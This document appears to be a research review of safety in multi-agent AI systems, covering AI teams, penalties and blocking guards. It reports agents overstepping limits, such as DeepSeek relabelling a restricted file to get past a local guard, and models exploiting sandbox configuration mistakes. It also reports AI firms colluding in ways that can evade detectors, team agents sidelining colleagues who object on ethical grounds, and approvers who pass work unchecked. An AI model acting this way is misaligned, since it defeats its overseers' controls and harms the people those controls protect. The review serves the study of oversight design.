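A panel of seven language models from different providers scored every proposal from 1 to 7 on a business rubric and an ethics rubric. The business rubric included originality, practicality and speed. The ethics rubric had eight parts, adapted from the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents. One task was to build a system that picks 50 news articles to maximise views while limiting misinformation. In the data for this task, false stories tended to attract more views. The other was to build one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues needed no judges for these tasks because they could count the false articles recommended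 and the sepsis cases missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, the teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics in both settings. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. About a fifth of that gap came from refusals, which were more common among single agents and earned almost full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, a gap of 2.27 points remained, which came from what the proposals contained.

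Language models may not be good judges of ethics, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed, but people and models both rated single agents higher than teams.

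How a team compares with a single agent depends on which model the agents run on. The table shows the team's average ethics score minus the single agent's, with each scored from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | no significant change |

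Shen and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from extra safety training for agents, since Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 specifically on tasks involving email. If so, aligning the individual model produced an improvement that no arrangement of roles in the study did. Despite the better average scores, Opus 4.5 teams still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and one about swaying voters.

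Three other models took only the consultancy tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 resembled Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed little difference between teams and single agents, because the single agents also scored badly on ethics. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to format their emails correctly, and the single agents scored higher on business. The study therefore shows that some models behave worse in teams, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

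A consultancy team also works through several rounds of email, so its proposals may be more ruthless partly because more work went into them, and not only because the agents had separate roles.

### How a team loses a constraint

The transcripts point to two ways in which a team of well-behaved agents can produce a bad plan.

The first is that an agent with a narrow sub-task loses sight of the constraint on the whole task. In the bank task, agents that handled financial projections or market research just did their part. A single agent, which saw the entire request, usually objected to targeting vulnerable borrowers.

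The code from one news task shows this. The single agent's program ranked articles lower if they looked false, and 20% of its top 50 were misinformation. On the team, one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50, which had 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. That ranking would make sense in a queue for fact-checkers, so this may have been a misunderstanding rather than a decision to trade ethics for views, though readers would have seen the same articles in either case.

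The second mechanism is that participants work around those who refuse, so a refusal that would end the project for a single agent doesn't end it for a team. When some agents in the consultancy declined to help, the others stopped emailing them and passed drafts to colleagues who were still taking part, so the communication director received mostly the work of agents willing to help. Shen, Zhu and colleagues also report in their summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, that agents who raised ethical concerns were sometimes left out of later conversations.

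Objections that did reach the final proposal often changed little besides its wording. Agents tended to accommodate one another, so they attached caveats to an unethical strategy instead of rejecting it. One bank proposal still targeted postcodes with low household incomes, but added a "Compliance Documentation Framework" for defending the plan to regulators. The proposal scored 5.5 out of 7 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

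The software team had internal review, in which a coding agent needed a colleague's approval for its work. In one run, an agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a method that maximised it. The colleague it asked for approval had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the work without comment. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not check for conflicts with their own code. They are like the honest approver who misses a false payment, and they evidently missed problems often.

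### Redrawing the organisation chart

To find out whether these teams were just badly organised, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some were flat, some ran everything through a central hub and some had random links. The versions also differed in their mix of specialists and generalists, and in the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics.

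The share of agents with harmless prompts had the largest effect. A higher share improved ethics scores and lowered business scores. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, against about 0.95 for a single agent, so dividing the work between just two agents was enough to lower the score.

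In the sweep, adding even a few agents with malicious prompts to a harmless team lowered its ethics score without a proportional gain in business. None of the organisation charts contained their effect, although separated duties are supposed to contain a single bad agent.

Operators also cannot assume that adding agents with alignment instructions will make a group safer. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) raised the share of such agents in simulated groups of ten. As the share rose, an index of group dysfunction fell sharply when the groups worked in English but increased when they worked in Japanese. The size of the effect deserves little weight, because the index combines several kinds of behaviour into one number and the Japanese reversal did not appear in every model Fukui tried.

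Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another test of roles, which looked at quality of work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

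The prompts made little difference. All three produced bad games that had incomprehensible interfaces, were hard to learn, and did not run at a playable speed.

The agents' coordination depended much more on the model. Swarms of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed around 900 changes to the code but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared work and still merged a high proportion of their changes.

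This was not a safety test, and a chief executive agent that could not rescue a game might still be able to stop a theft. But the roles existed only in the prompts. Anthropic does not describe any power that came with them, such as a repository that accepted changes only from the chief executive. In the payments team, by contrast, the approver's power comes from the bank connection, which works the same way whether or not the proposer respects the approver.

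### A reviewer that nobody can go around

The results count against several common designs. When specialists divide a task and one agent compiles their work, the group can more easily lose a constraint. Agents can ignore a colleague that raises ethical concerns but has no power. Peer approval is a weak safeguard when the author chooses the reviewer, as the coding agents did, and the reviewer isn't separately required to check the result against the original constraint.

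Neither the consultancy nor the software team really had separation of duties, so none of this shows that it fails. The exchange's software could choose the approver, attach every earlier rejection to the draft, and refuse to pay without an approval. A proposer could then no longer take a rejected payment to a more lenient colleague. The approver would also read the contract directly instead of relying on the proposer's account of it. Shen and colleagues suggest that future work study monitor agents and organisation-level constraints as remedies.

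Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, built a similar system for writing documents. A Composer agent drafts from source documents. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. A Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, and the draft usually needs 85 to pass. The Critic has no function for opening the sources, so it cannot look them up even if another agent persuades it to. Waites's reason for using both reviewers is that one who knows the evidence exists may overlook a badly made argument, while one without the evidence cannot detect invented claims.

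In one case, the system had to summarise a body of literature from a search transcript that contained only titles, authors and snippets. The Composer invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. A plain list of the papers later passed the Corroborator but scored 28 with the Critic. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85. Together, the two reviewers had made honest refusal the easiest way to pass. In the consultancy, by contrast, refusing had removed an agent from the conversation.

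Across 474 projects, the Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked. Waites takes the even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but rejecting documents at random with even odds would have produced a similar rate, and the rate doesn't show how many rejections were correct. In the literature case, the Corroborator also labelled the second draft fabricated, although that draft admitted the problem and asked for clarification. Scores rose by about 25 points between first and last drafts, but the Composer was revising to satisfy the Critic, which awarded those scores. Waites did not compare the group with a single agent or an ordinary team, used only one family of models and supervised the work throughout. He accepts that the observations motivate controlled experiments but cannot replace them.

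Dividing information among agents can also worsen a group's decisions, because the group has to act on facts that only one agent knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. After a discussion and a vote, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

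A veto might help here, since an auditor who alone has seen the bank statement would not need to win a vote, but it would still have to trust its own evidence over the group's opinion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that conformity can push individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. This is a reason to have reviewers record their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

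A veto also gives an unverified agent new power. Although a bad approver cannot create payments, it can reject every honest one, and an overcautious approver would do the same harm unintentionally. The exchange would need an appeal process that does not give agents another way to bypass the reviewer.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving the bank task to four arrangements of the same model: a single agent, a team without a reviewer, a team whose reviewer can only advise, and a team whose reviewer must approve the proposal before it goes to the client. Half of the reviewers would see the client's full request and data, and the other half would see only the team's draft. The experimenters would then put one malicious agent into each role in turn and count how many harmful proposals reached the client and how many sound ones were held back.

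## When do penalties deter AI agents?

An approver can stop a false payment, but it cannot make a late payer pay on time or keep two sellers from both cutting steel production to raise the price. An institution has to rely on penalties to deter conduct like this, and they work only if they change what agents decide to do.

### The deterrence condition

The fine on flooding deterred an agent only if it had to pay often enough, and how often depends on the gain from flooding and the size of the fine. If an agent gains 40 by breaking a norm and the penalty is 100, the institution has to catch at least 40% of breaches, because 0.4 × 100 = 40.

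Pierucci and colleagues write the general condition as

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from violating. The operator can raise *p* by watching more closely, or raise *S*. With a penalty of 200, a 20% chance is enough. But an exchange can only take what it can reach. If the agent has 50 on deposit and nothing else to lose, the chance of detection has to be 80%, however large the official fine.

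*p* is high only if most breaches are both reported and proven. If trading partners report half of all breaches and the exchange can prove half of those reports, *p* is 25%. The agent's decision also depends on its own estimate of *p*, so a monitor it has never heard of won't deter it until the first penalty.

Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence because they reduce what an agent gains by complying. If the institution penalises a compliant agent with probability *q*, complying costs *qS* on average, and the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ Δπ. In the example, a *q* of 10% raises the required detection rate from 40% to 50%. Mistaken penalties can also drive honest firms away. Suppose 20 of a thousand agents break a norm in a week, and the monitor catches 40% of them but also flags 10% of the others. The exchange then fines 8 violators and 98 honest agents. Fines cost an honest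 agent 10 a week on average, so a firm that earns less than that from the exchange would do better to leave.

An operator can protect honest agents by tolerating a few complaints, but a dishonest agent can then cheat up to that limit without penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) models a merchant whose reputation suffers only when complaints exceed the number that mistakes alone would produce. A perfectly calculating merchant can lie just enough to stay below that threshold. On the paper's scale, the harm to consumers is 0.023 in the base case, 0.088 if detection drops to 30%, and 0.125 if false complaints quadruple to 20%. A language model instructed to exploit the tolerance could not find the threshold. It fabricated too often, at rates between 0.47 and 0.77, and its reputation collapsed.

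All of this assumes that the agent responds to payoffs, and that the institution measures them in something the agent is pursuing.

### A market with two firms and two products

Bracale Syrnikov led the most direct test of the condition, the companion experiment to the substitution argument. It uses a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises.

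Two firms can make two products, A and B, and each firm can make up to 100 units a round. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while Firm 2 has the opposite costs. The price of each product is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit the two firms make.

At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444. The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70, each firm earns $1,800, and buyers pay more for fewer units. Either firm could then earn another $200 in a single round by also making the other's product, so the division lasts only while neither does so.

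Language models made the production decisions. Their prompts told them to maximise their firm's long-run profit. They saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes from one round to the next, but they could not send each other messages. Pierucci and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned.** The agents received no rules about competition.
- **Constitutional.** A fixed notice in the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned that somebody might be monitoring production, but ignoring it had no consequence.
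- **Institutional.** A program monitored the market and imposed penalties.

The program's detector used fixed formulas and no language model. It checked whether firms changed their output in the same direction at once, whether their quantities barely differed over several rounds, whether one firm dominated a product, and whether a firm concentrated on one product. It measured dominance by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly.

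A firm first received a warning, which cost nothing. It was then fined 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit in successive steps, with a minimum of $200. The last step was a suspension, lasting five rounds for example, during which the firm produced nothing. Warnings and suspensions expired after a time. A firm could earn a credit through two clean rounds and use it to lower its fine by one level, but it got no relief while the dominance measure stayed above 0.65. Every round, both firms saw a notice with their standing, any fines and advice on how to recover.

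This schedule deters a firm only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from dividing the market, which is about $356 more a round than competing. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so the firm must have at least a 56% chance of paying it. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

Each regime had 90 runs. Three pairings used the same model for both firms (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three mixed them. The team graded each run from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion, according to how far dominance and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels. A run scored 4 if a firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product, compared with 64% in competition.

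| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with mild collusion (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

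### Did the penalties deter?

The institution clearly changed the agents' behaviour, but the threat of a penalty was seldom enough. In 81 of the 90 runs, it had to take at least one enforcement action. In all, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the runs with enforcement, the first sanction took effect around round five on average. The agents mostly started to divide the market, were penalised and then changed course. Correcting agents in this way is useful when harm builds up slowly over many rounds, but it would not help against an agent that empties the settlement account in round one.

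The notices, rather than the fines, may have corrected the agents' behavior. They advised firms to "diversify across commodities", and a language model might follow that advice as it would any other instruction. Agents under the constitutional regime got one fixed text and no feedback on their own conduct, so comparing the two regimes doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. A regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

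The collusion tier, which is used to measure success, consists of dominance and specialisation, which the detector also penalised. But firms can collude without either. If both firms kept their competitive mix of products and cut every quantity by 18%, prices would rise from $63 to $70, the same as when they divide the market, and each firm would earn about $1,582 a round instead of $1,444. Market shares and specialisation would be the same as in competition, so the run would get a tier of 0. The detector would probably miss this collusion too, unless both firms made the cut in the same round.

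Total profit per run fell from about $79,800 without governance to $66,800 with the institution, but the fines account for some of that drop. The profit figures therefore don't show whether buyers gained.

The team also tuned the institution to this market. It tried a small set of designs, dropped those that failed to reduce severe market division, and tested the best on a second family of models. It then fixed the settings and ran the reported experiments afresh, so the result is not just the best of many runs. Still, the result shows what a penalty schedule can do after its designers have fitted it to one market and one outcome. The experiments tested only one wording of the prohibition. They also involved only two firms, which could not exchange messages, so the agents had few ways to coordinate that the detector did not cover.

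### Penalties that agents impose on one another

When a program collects every fine, enforcement takes no resources from the agents. Many institutions instead depend on agents to punish each other, as with peer sanctions in the steel exchange.

*CoopEval* compares the two approaches on the same games. Six models, told to maximise their own points, made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

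| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability | 0.59 |
| Reputation | New partners each round, who see a player's recent record | 0.32 |
| Extended reputation | They also see the records of that player's past partners | 0.23 |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party with a public plan move for them | 0.70 |
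| Contracts | Binding payments between players that depend on their moves | 0.80 |

A contract is in effect a penalty with a 100% detection rate. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, defecting always raises an agent's payoff by 1, so a contract that transfers 2 from each defector to the other player makes cooperating the better choice. The agents had to propose the contracts themselves and vote on them, but one good proposal was often enough.

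Under reputation, defectors are penalized only if strangers decide to penalize them. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A record of cooperation therefore brought little benefit, which weakens deterrence as false accusations do. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that contracts also make the new incentives easier to understand, while agents have to interpret a history. It cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might rank higher.

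Agents may also be unwilling to pay to punish others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents running on the same model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. Each agent joined a group with or without sanctions, then decided how much to contribute to its group's common pot. The pot grew by 60% and the group's members shared it equally. In a group of seven, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so each does best by contributing nothing, though all do better if everyone contributes. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

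In the human experiment on which this one is based, people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model handed out more rewards than punishments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the people did, and chose the sanctioning group 99.6% of the time. But it imposed only about one punishment for every 17 rewards, and GPT-4o never punished. The penalties imposed cannot explain why these groups cooperated, although the possibility of punishment may have had some effect.

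*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares a similar game with and without a punishment stage. Punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but lowered those of language-model agents of every size tested by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

A simulated barter market shows how large the losses from peer punishment can be. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for every unit it made and gained 3 points for every unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that accepted a swap could take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51 on, saboteurs that ran fixed code and always cheated joined the market, until there were 16 of them. The table shows the average honest agent's points.

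| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that executes trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Monitor with escalating penalties | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

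Agents in the last condition could spend 1 point to take 3 from any agent. Their market did much worse than the one with communication alone, even before the first saboteur arrived. The paper attributes the poor result to free-riding, with each agent leaving the punishment to others. But if agents had declined to punish, the two markets should have done about equally well. More likely, some agents did punish, destroying 4 points in total with each sanction, or the threat of punishment discouraged trade.

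Contracts ranked first in CoopEval but below plain communication here. Agents lost 6 points for a breach, twice the value of a traded unit, and the software deducted the penalty automatically. They still breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, though saboteurs must have committed some of those breaches. The larger problem was the work of agreeing a contract, which required a proposal, a review and a signature. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 proposed contracts and let another 725 lapse. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

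The monitor with escalating penalties was adapted from the institution in the Cournot experiment. For example, it flagged agents that cheated in more than 40% of their recent trades, and fined them 2, 4 and then 6 points before suspending them for three rounds. Honest agents earned 7% more with this monitor than with communication alone, but this is weak evidence for the penalties because each condition was run only once. When the experimenters replaced the fixed saboteurs in the mediated market with language models, the first hostile prompt they tried raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, and the most damaging one lowered them by 13%. Differences of a few per cent could easily be chance. The gap between the mediator and peer punishment is far larger, and the mediator never punishes anyone, since neither side can cheat once both have handed it a trade.

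### Does stronger reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, mostly cooperated less than conventional models in the public-goods game, even though deterrence seems to require an agent that can calculate. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, while the conventional models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7. It gave 5 or fewer tokens 69% of the time and chose the group without sanctions in 72% of its decisions. In one of those decisions, it explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Li and Shirado, likewise found that reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less across six economic games.

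More reasoning sometimes came with more cooperation. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, and it punished more. But they tested high effort in only one run, and the agents earned the least in that run.

CoopEval offers a cleaner comparison because it tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The two versions scored similarly under repetition (0.63 with reasoning, 0.65 without), mediation (0.87 and 0.85) and contracts (1.06 and 1.14). Side payments can push contract scores above 1. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, was the only one that often cooperated without a mechanism, but it scored just 0.24 under mediation and 0.45 under contracts.

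These results would make sense if capable models are good at finding the move that benefits them most, so that they cooperate when a mechanism rewards cooperation and free-ride when it doesn't. CoopEval's simulation of selection is consistent with this. As higher-scoring models gradually displaced the others, the average score fell to 0.02 without a mechanism but rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts. As agents become more capable, operators can therefore rely less on them to cooperate without an incentive, and errors in the penalty schedule matter more. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern needs checking on current ones.

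### Agents that respond the wrong way, or not at all

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent will break any rule it profits from breaking unless a penalty stops it. Many agents comply without a penalty, and stating one makes some of them less likely to comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to buy toner cartridges for a company. A regulation in the prompt required the vendor to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

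With a firmly worded rule and no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the experimenters added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. By the deterrence condition, a $2,400 fine would be enough to deter violations only if an audit were certain. When the experimenters instead described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

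Gemini had apparently treated the rule as binding until the prompt mentioned a fine for breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. However, the prompt mentioned both a modest fine and a low risk of audit, and the low risk of audit may have reduced compliance more than the fine did.

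They recommend leaving penalty amounts out of the prompts of models that behave like Gemini. An open exchange can hardly do that, because agents that do weigh the penalty need to know its size. It would have to set penalties high enough to deter from the start, since a weak published fine can be worse than none. Publicising enforcement may also help. With a softly worded rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, and 92% once the prompt mentioned that another company had paid a fine. Other pressures can outweigh a penalty. Under the same rule and fine, a request that cited an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

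Some agents do not treat a penalty as a loss. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model, that could punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. The profile of one agent, Anchor, included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The paper compared a town without enforcement to two towns that sanctioned an agent after a report against it was proven. In one, reports were proven at random, at rates taken from Australian crime statistics, while in the other a signed record of every action made proof certain.

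| Crimes in five runs | No enforcement | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 191 | 267 | 260 |
| All agents except Anchor | 39 | 18 | 9 |

Crime fell among the other nine agents, as deterrence theory predicts, although the numbers are small. Anchor committed more crimes than before. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict, which its profile called for, so the *S* in the deterrence condition may have been negative for Anchor. It later attacked agents that had reported it.

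The chance of a sanction was low in both towns because victims had to go to a police station to report a crime and rarely did. Even when proof was certain, only 11 of the 260 crimes led to a sanction. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then let agents report from anywhere. In that study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The researchers helped design a system for blocking crimes in advance, so they have an interest in penalties failing, but they registered their hypotheses before the main runs and published all of them.

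Anchor is an extreme case, because its instructions came close to ordering it to commit crimes. But an operator of a population of unverified agents has to allow for such instructions, and the average violation rate may not reveal them. The penalties restrained agents that committed few crimes but not the one that committed the most. Fines had just as little effect on the saboteurs in the barter market. Suspension could still limit the harm from Anchor and the saboteurs, because it keeps an agent away from its victims whatever the agent's preferences.

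### When a penalty is only a number

In the Cournot market, CoopEval and the barter market, the penalty was a number that the software subtracted from a score, and it mattered because the agent's instructions were to maximise that score. Anagnou and Salge criticise this shortcut, and the results don't show how agents with other instructions would respond. A purchasing agent whose principal has asked only for fast delivery may ignore a €2,400 fine.

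Other penalties depend less on what the prompt says about money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including rejecting an agent's output, lowering its chance of being chosen for valuable transactions, and restricting its access to the network. A week's suspension from trading would stop a manufacturer's purchasing agent from buying steel, which would obstruct almost any task the manufacturer gave it. Such a penalty affects the agent's reasoning because it interferes with the task, provided that the agent expects the suspension and is still working on the task when it comes.

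A penalty can also be part of the training signal for an agent that is still learning. It then changes the model's future behaviour whether or not the model anticipated it. Pierucci and colleagues propose training models on an institution's records of violations and sanctions, but they have not tried it. The training would also fail to penalise violations that the detector misses. In the Cournot market, it would reward firms that raised prices by cutting output evenly.

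When the exchange fines an agent, the firm behind it loses money, even if the agent never takes the fine into account. The firm can respond by rewriting the prompt, switching to another model or withdrawing the agent. Deterrence then depends on people noticing the fine, tracing it to the agent's conduct and caring enough to act. That takes days or weeks, during which the agent can keep trading as before.

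## Is it safer to block forbidden actions than to punish them?

An agent can do a lot of damage if a fine takes weeks to reach a person who cares about it. Blocking, or regimentation, prevents that damage, even from an agent like Anchor that invites penalties. For harm that nobody can undo, such as the loss of the exchange's settlement account, blocking is safer wherever it is possible. However, it often isn't possible, and an agent may keep trying after it is blocked.

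### What a block needs

Blocking requires every relevant action to pass through a checkpoint, as bids on the steel exchange pass through a governor. If two purchasing agents talk on some other network, no checkpoint can stop them. Even systems built to contain a model can be misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through transcripts of recent tests on unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's sandbox tooling, which isolates a model from other systems, the search found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none of these compromised an outside system.

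The institution also has to define the forbidden actions in advance. Checking "no bid larger than the deposit" takes one comparison, but checking "no bid meant to mislead other buyers" requires a guess about intent, and wrong guesses stop honest work. Suppose the exchange handles a million orders a day, of which 100 are forbidden. Its checkpoint catches all 100 but also stops one honest order in a thousand, or about 1,000. If each forbidden order would do €50 of damage and each wrongly blocked one costs its firm €10, the checkpoint prevents €5,000 of harm at a cost of €10,000. If each forbidden order would do €50,000 of damage, it prevents €5 million of harm at the same cost. For minor offences that are hard to define, a penalty is usually better, since the exchange can refund a mistaken fine.

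Finally, the checkpoint needs a reliable record of who authorised what. Say a manufacturer allows its agent to spend up to €100,000 per order. If the exchange reads that limit from the agent's own message, the agent can raise it, so the exchange needs to read it from the form the manufacturer signed at registration, where only the manufacturer can raise it.

### A confidential file and two specialists

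The August 2026 study by Abdullah X, the first from the POLIS research programme, tested how much that record matters. In the study, an AI planning agent works for an organisation called Alpha and holds a restricted file that needs a specialist's attention. The agent may give the file to a specialist inside Alpha. Using a specialist at another organisation, Beta, is worth more to the agent, but that specialist may receive the file only after approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised clean-up of its contents.

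The external route was always worth 10 points. Abdullah X varied the temptation by making the internal route worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points. Asking for approval and then going to Beta was worth 9. Combining the four point values with six fields of work (such as law and procurement) and four types of scenario gave 96 scenarios. Four models went through each one, so every regime had 384 episodes.

| Regime | Realised violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
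|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short prompt stating the rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Local guard | 22 | 93.2% |
| Provenance guard | 0 | 95.6% |

The two guards were programs that checked each action and could block it. The local guard read the file's current label, which showed whether the file was allowed to leave Alpha. The provenance guard read a permanent record of the original restriction and any later approval or authorised clean-up.

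With no institution, agents never broke the rule when the internal route had as high a payoff as the external one. When the internal route's payoff was only 2, they broke the rule in 20.8% of episodes.

All 22 failures of the local guard occurred in one type of scenario, in which the agent could summarise, translate or relabel the file before passing it on. Some of these edits switched the label to "allowed" although nobody had lifted the restriction. In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote that the current policy ruled out the more valuable route, then relabelled the file and sent it to Beta, and the guard let it through as designed.

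Abdullah X built this hole on purpose and tested whether models would use it. DeepSeek used it in all 18 of these episodes in which the internal route offered a lower reward than the external one, and in none of the six in which the rewards were equal. Mistral Small 4 committed the other four violations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini never used the hole. The prompt told agents that the guard checked the visible label. Agents that had to discover this themselves might have used the hole less often.

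The provenance guard blocked transfers that relied on relabelling and still allowed legitimate ones, because it counted approval and authorised clean-up, but not relabelling, as events that change what an agent may do. The approach still depends on somebody recording those events correctly, and it protects the file rather than the information in it. Outside the experiment, an agent that has read a confidential file could put its contents into an ordinary email, which has no such record attached.

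### Agents that never tried and agents that failed

The table shows zero violations under both the detailed prompt and the provenance guard, but for different reasons. No agent attempted a forbidden transfer under the detailed prompt, while the guard blocked attempts in 51 episodes. With no institution, nothing blocks an attempt, so the 46 violations there are a rough baseline for attempts, and the guard did not make agents less likely to try.

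An operator who sees only the final count can't tell these cases apart, even though they would fail in different ways. If the guard goes down for an hour, an exchange that relies on it is exposed to every attempt made in that hour. An exchange that relies on the prompt has no other safeguard if a new model follows the prompt less closely.

The prompt was also less reliable than the guard at keeping violations at zero. After the file's original permission was added to the detailed rule, which should only have made the rule clearer, agents committed seven violations. In separate episodes with a reworded task, agents committed violations 1.7% of the time under the detailed prompt and never under the provenance guard. Agents completed almost the same number of tasks under both regimes, but the average task was worth 6.2 points under the prompt and 6.8 under the guard, after small deductions for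 steps such as asking for approval. The prompt told agents to use a permitted internal route if there was one, so they may have taken that route for 2 points when they could have asked for approval and earned 9.

None of the six regimes combined the detailed prompt with the provenance guard. Combining them would be the obvious choice for an operator, since the prompt would reduce attempts and the guard would catch the rest.

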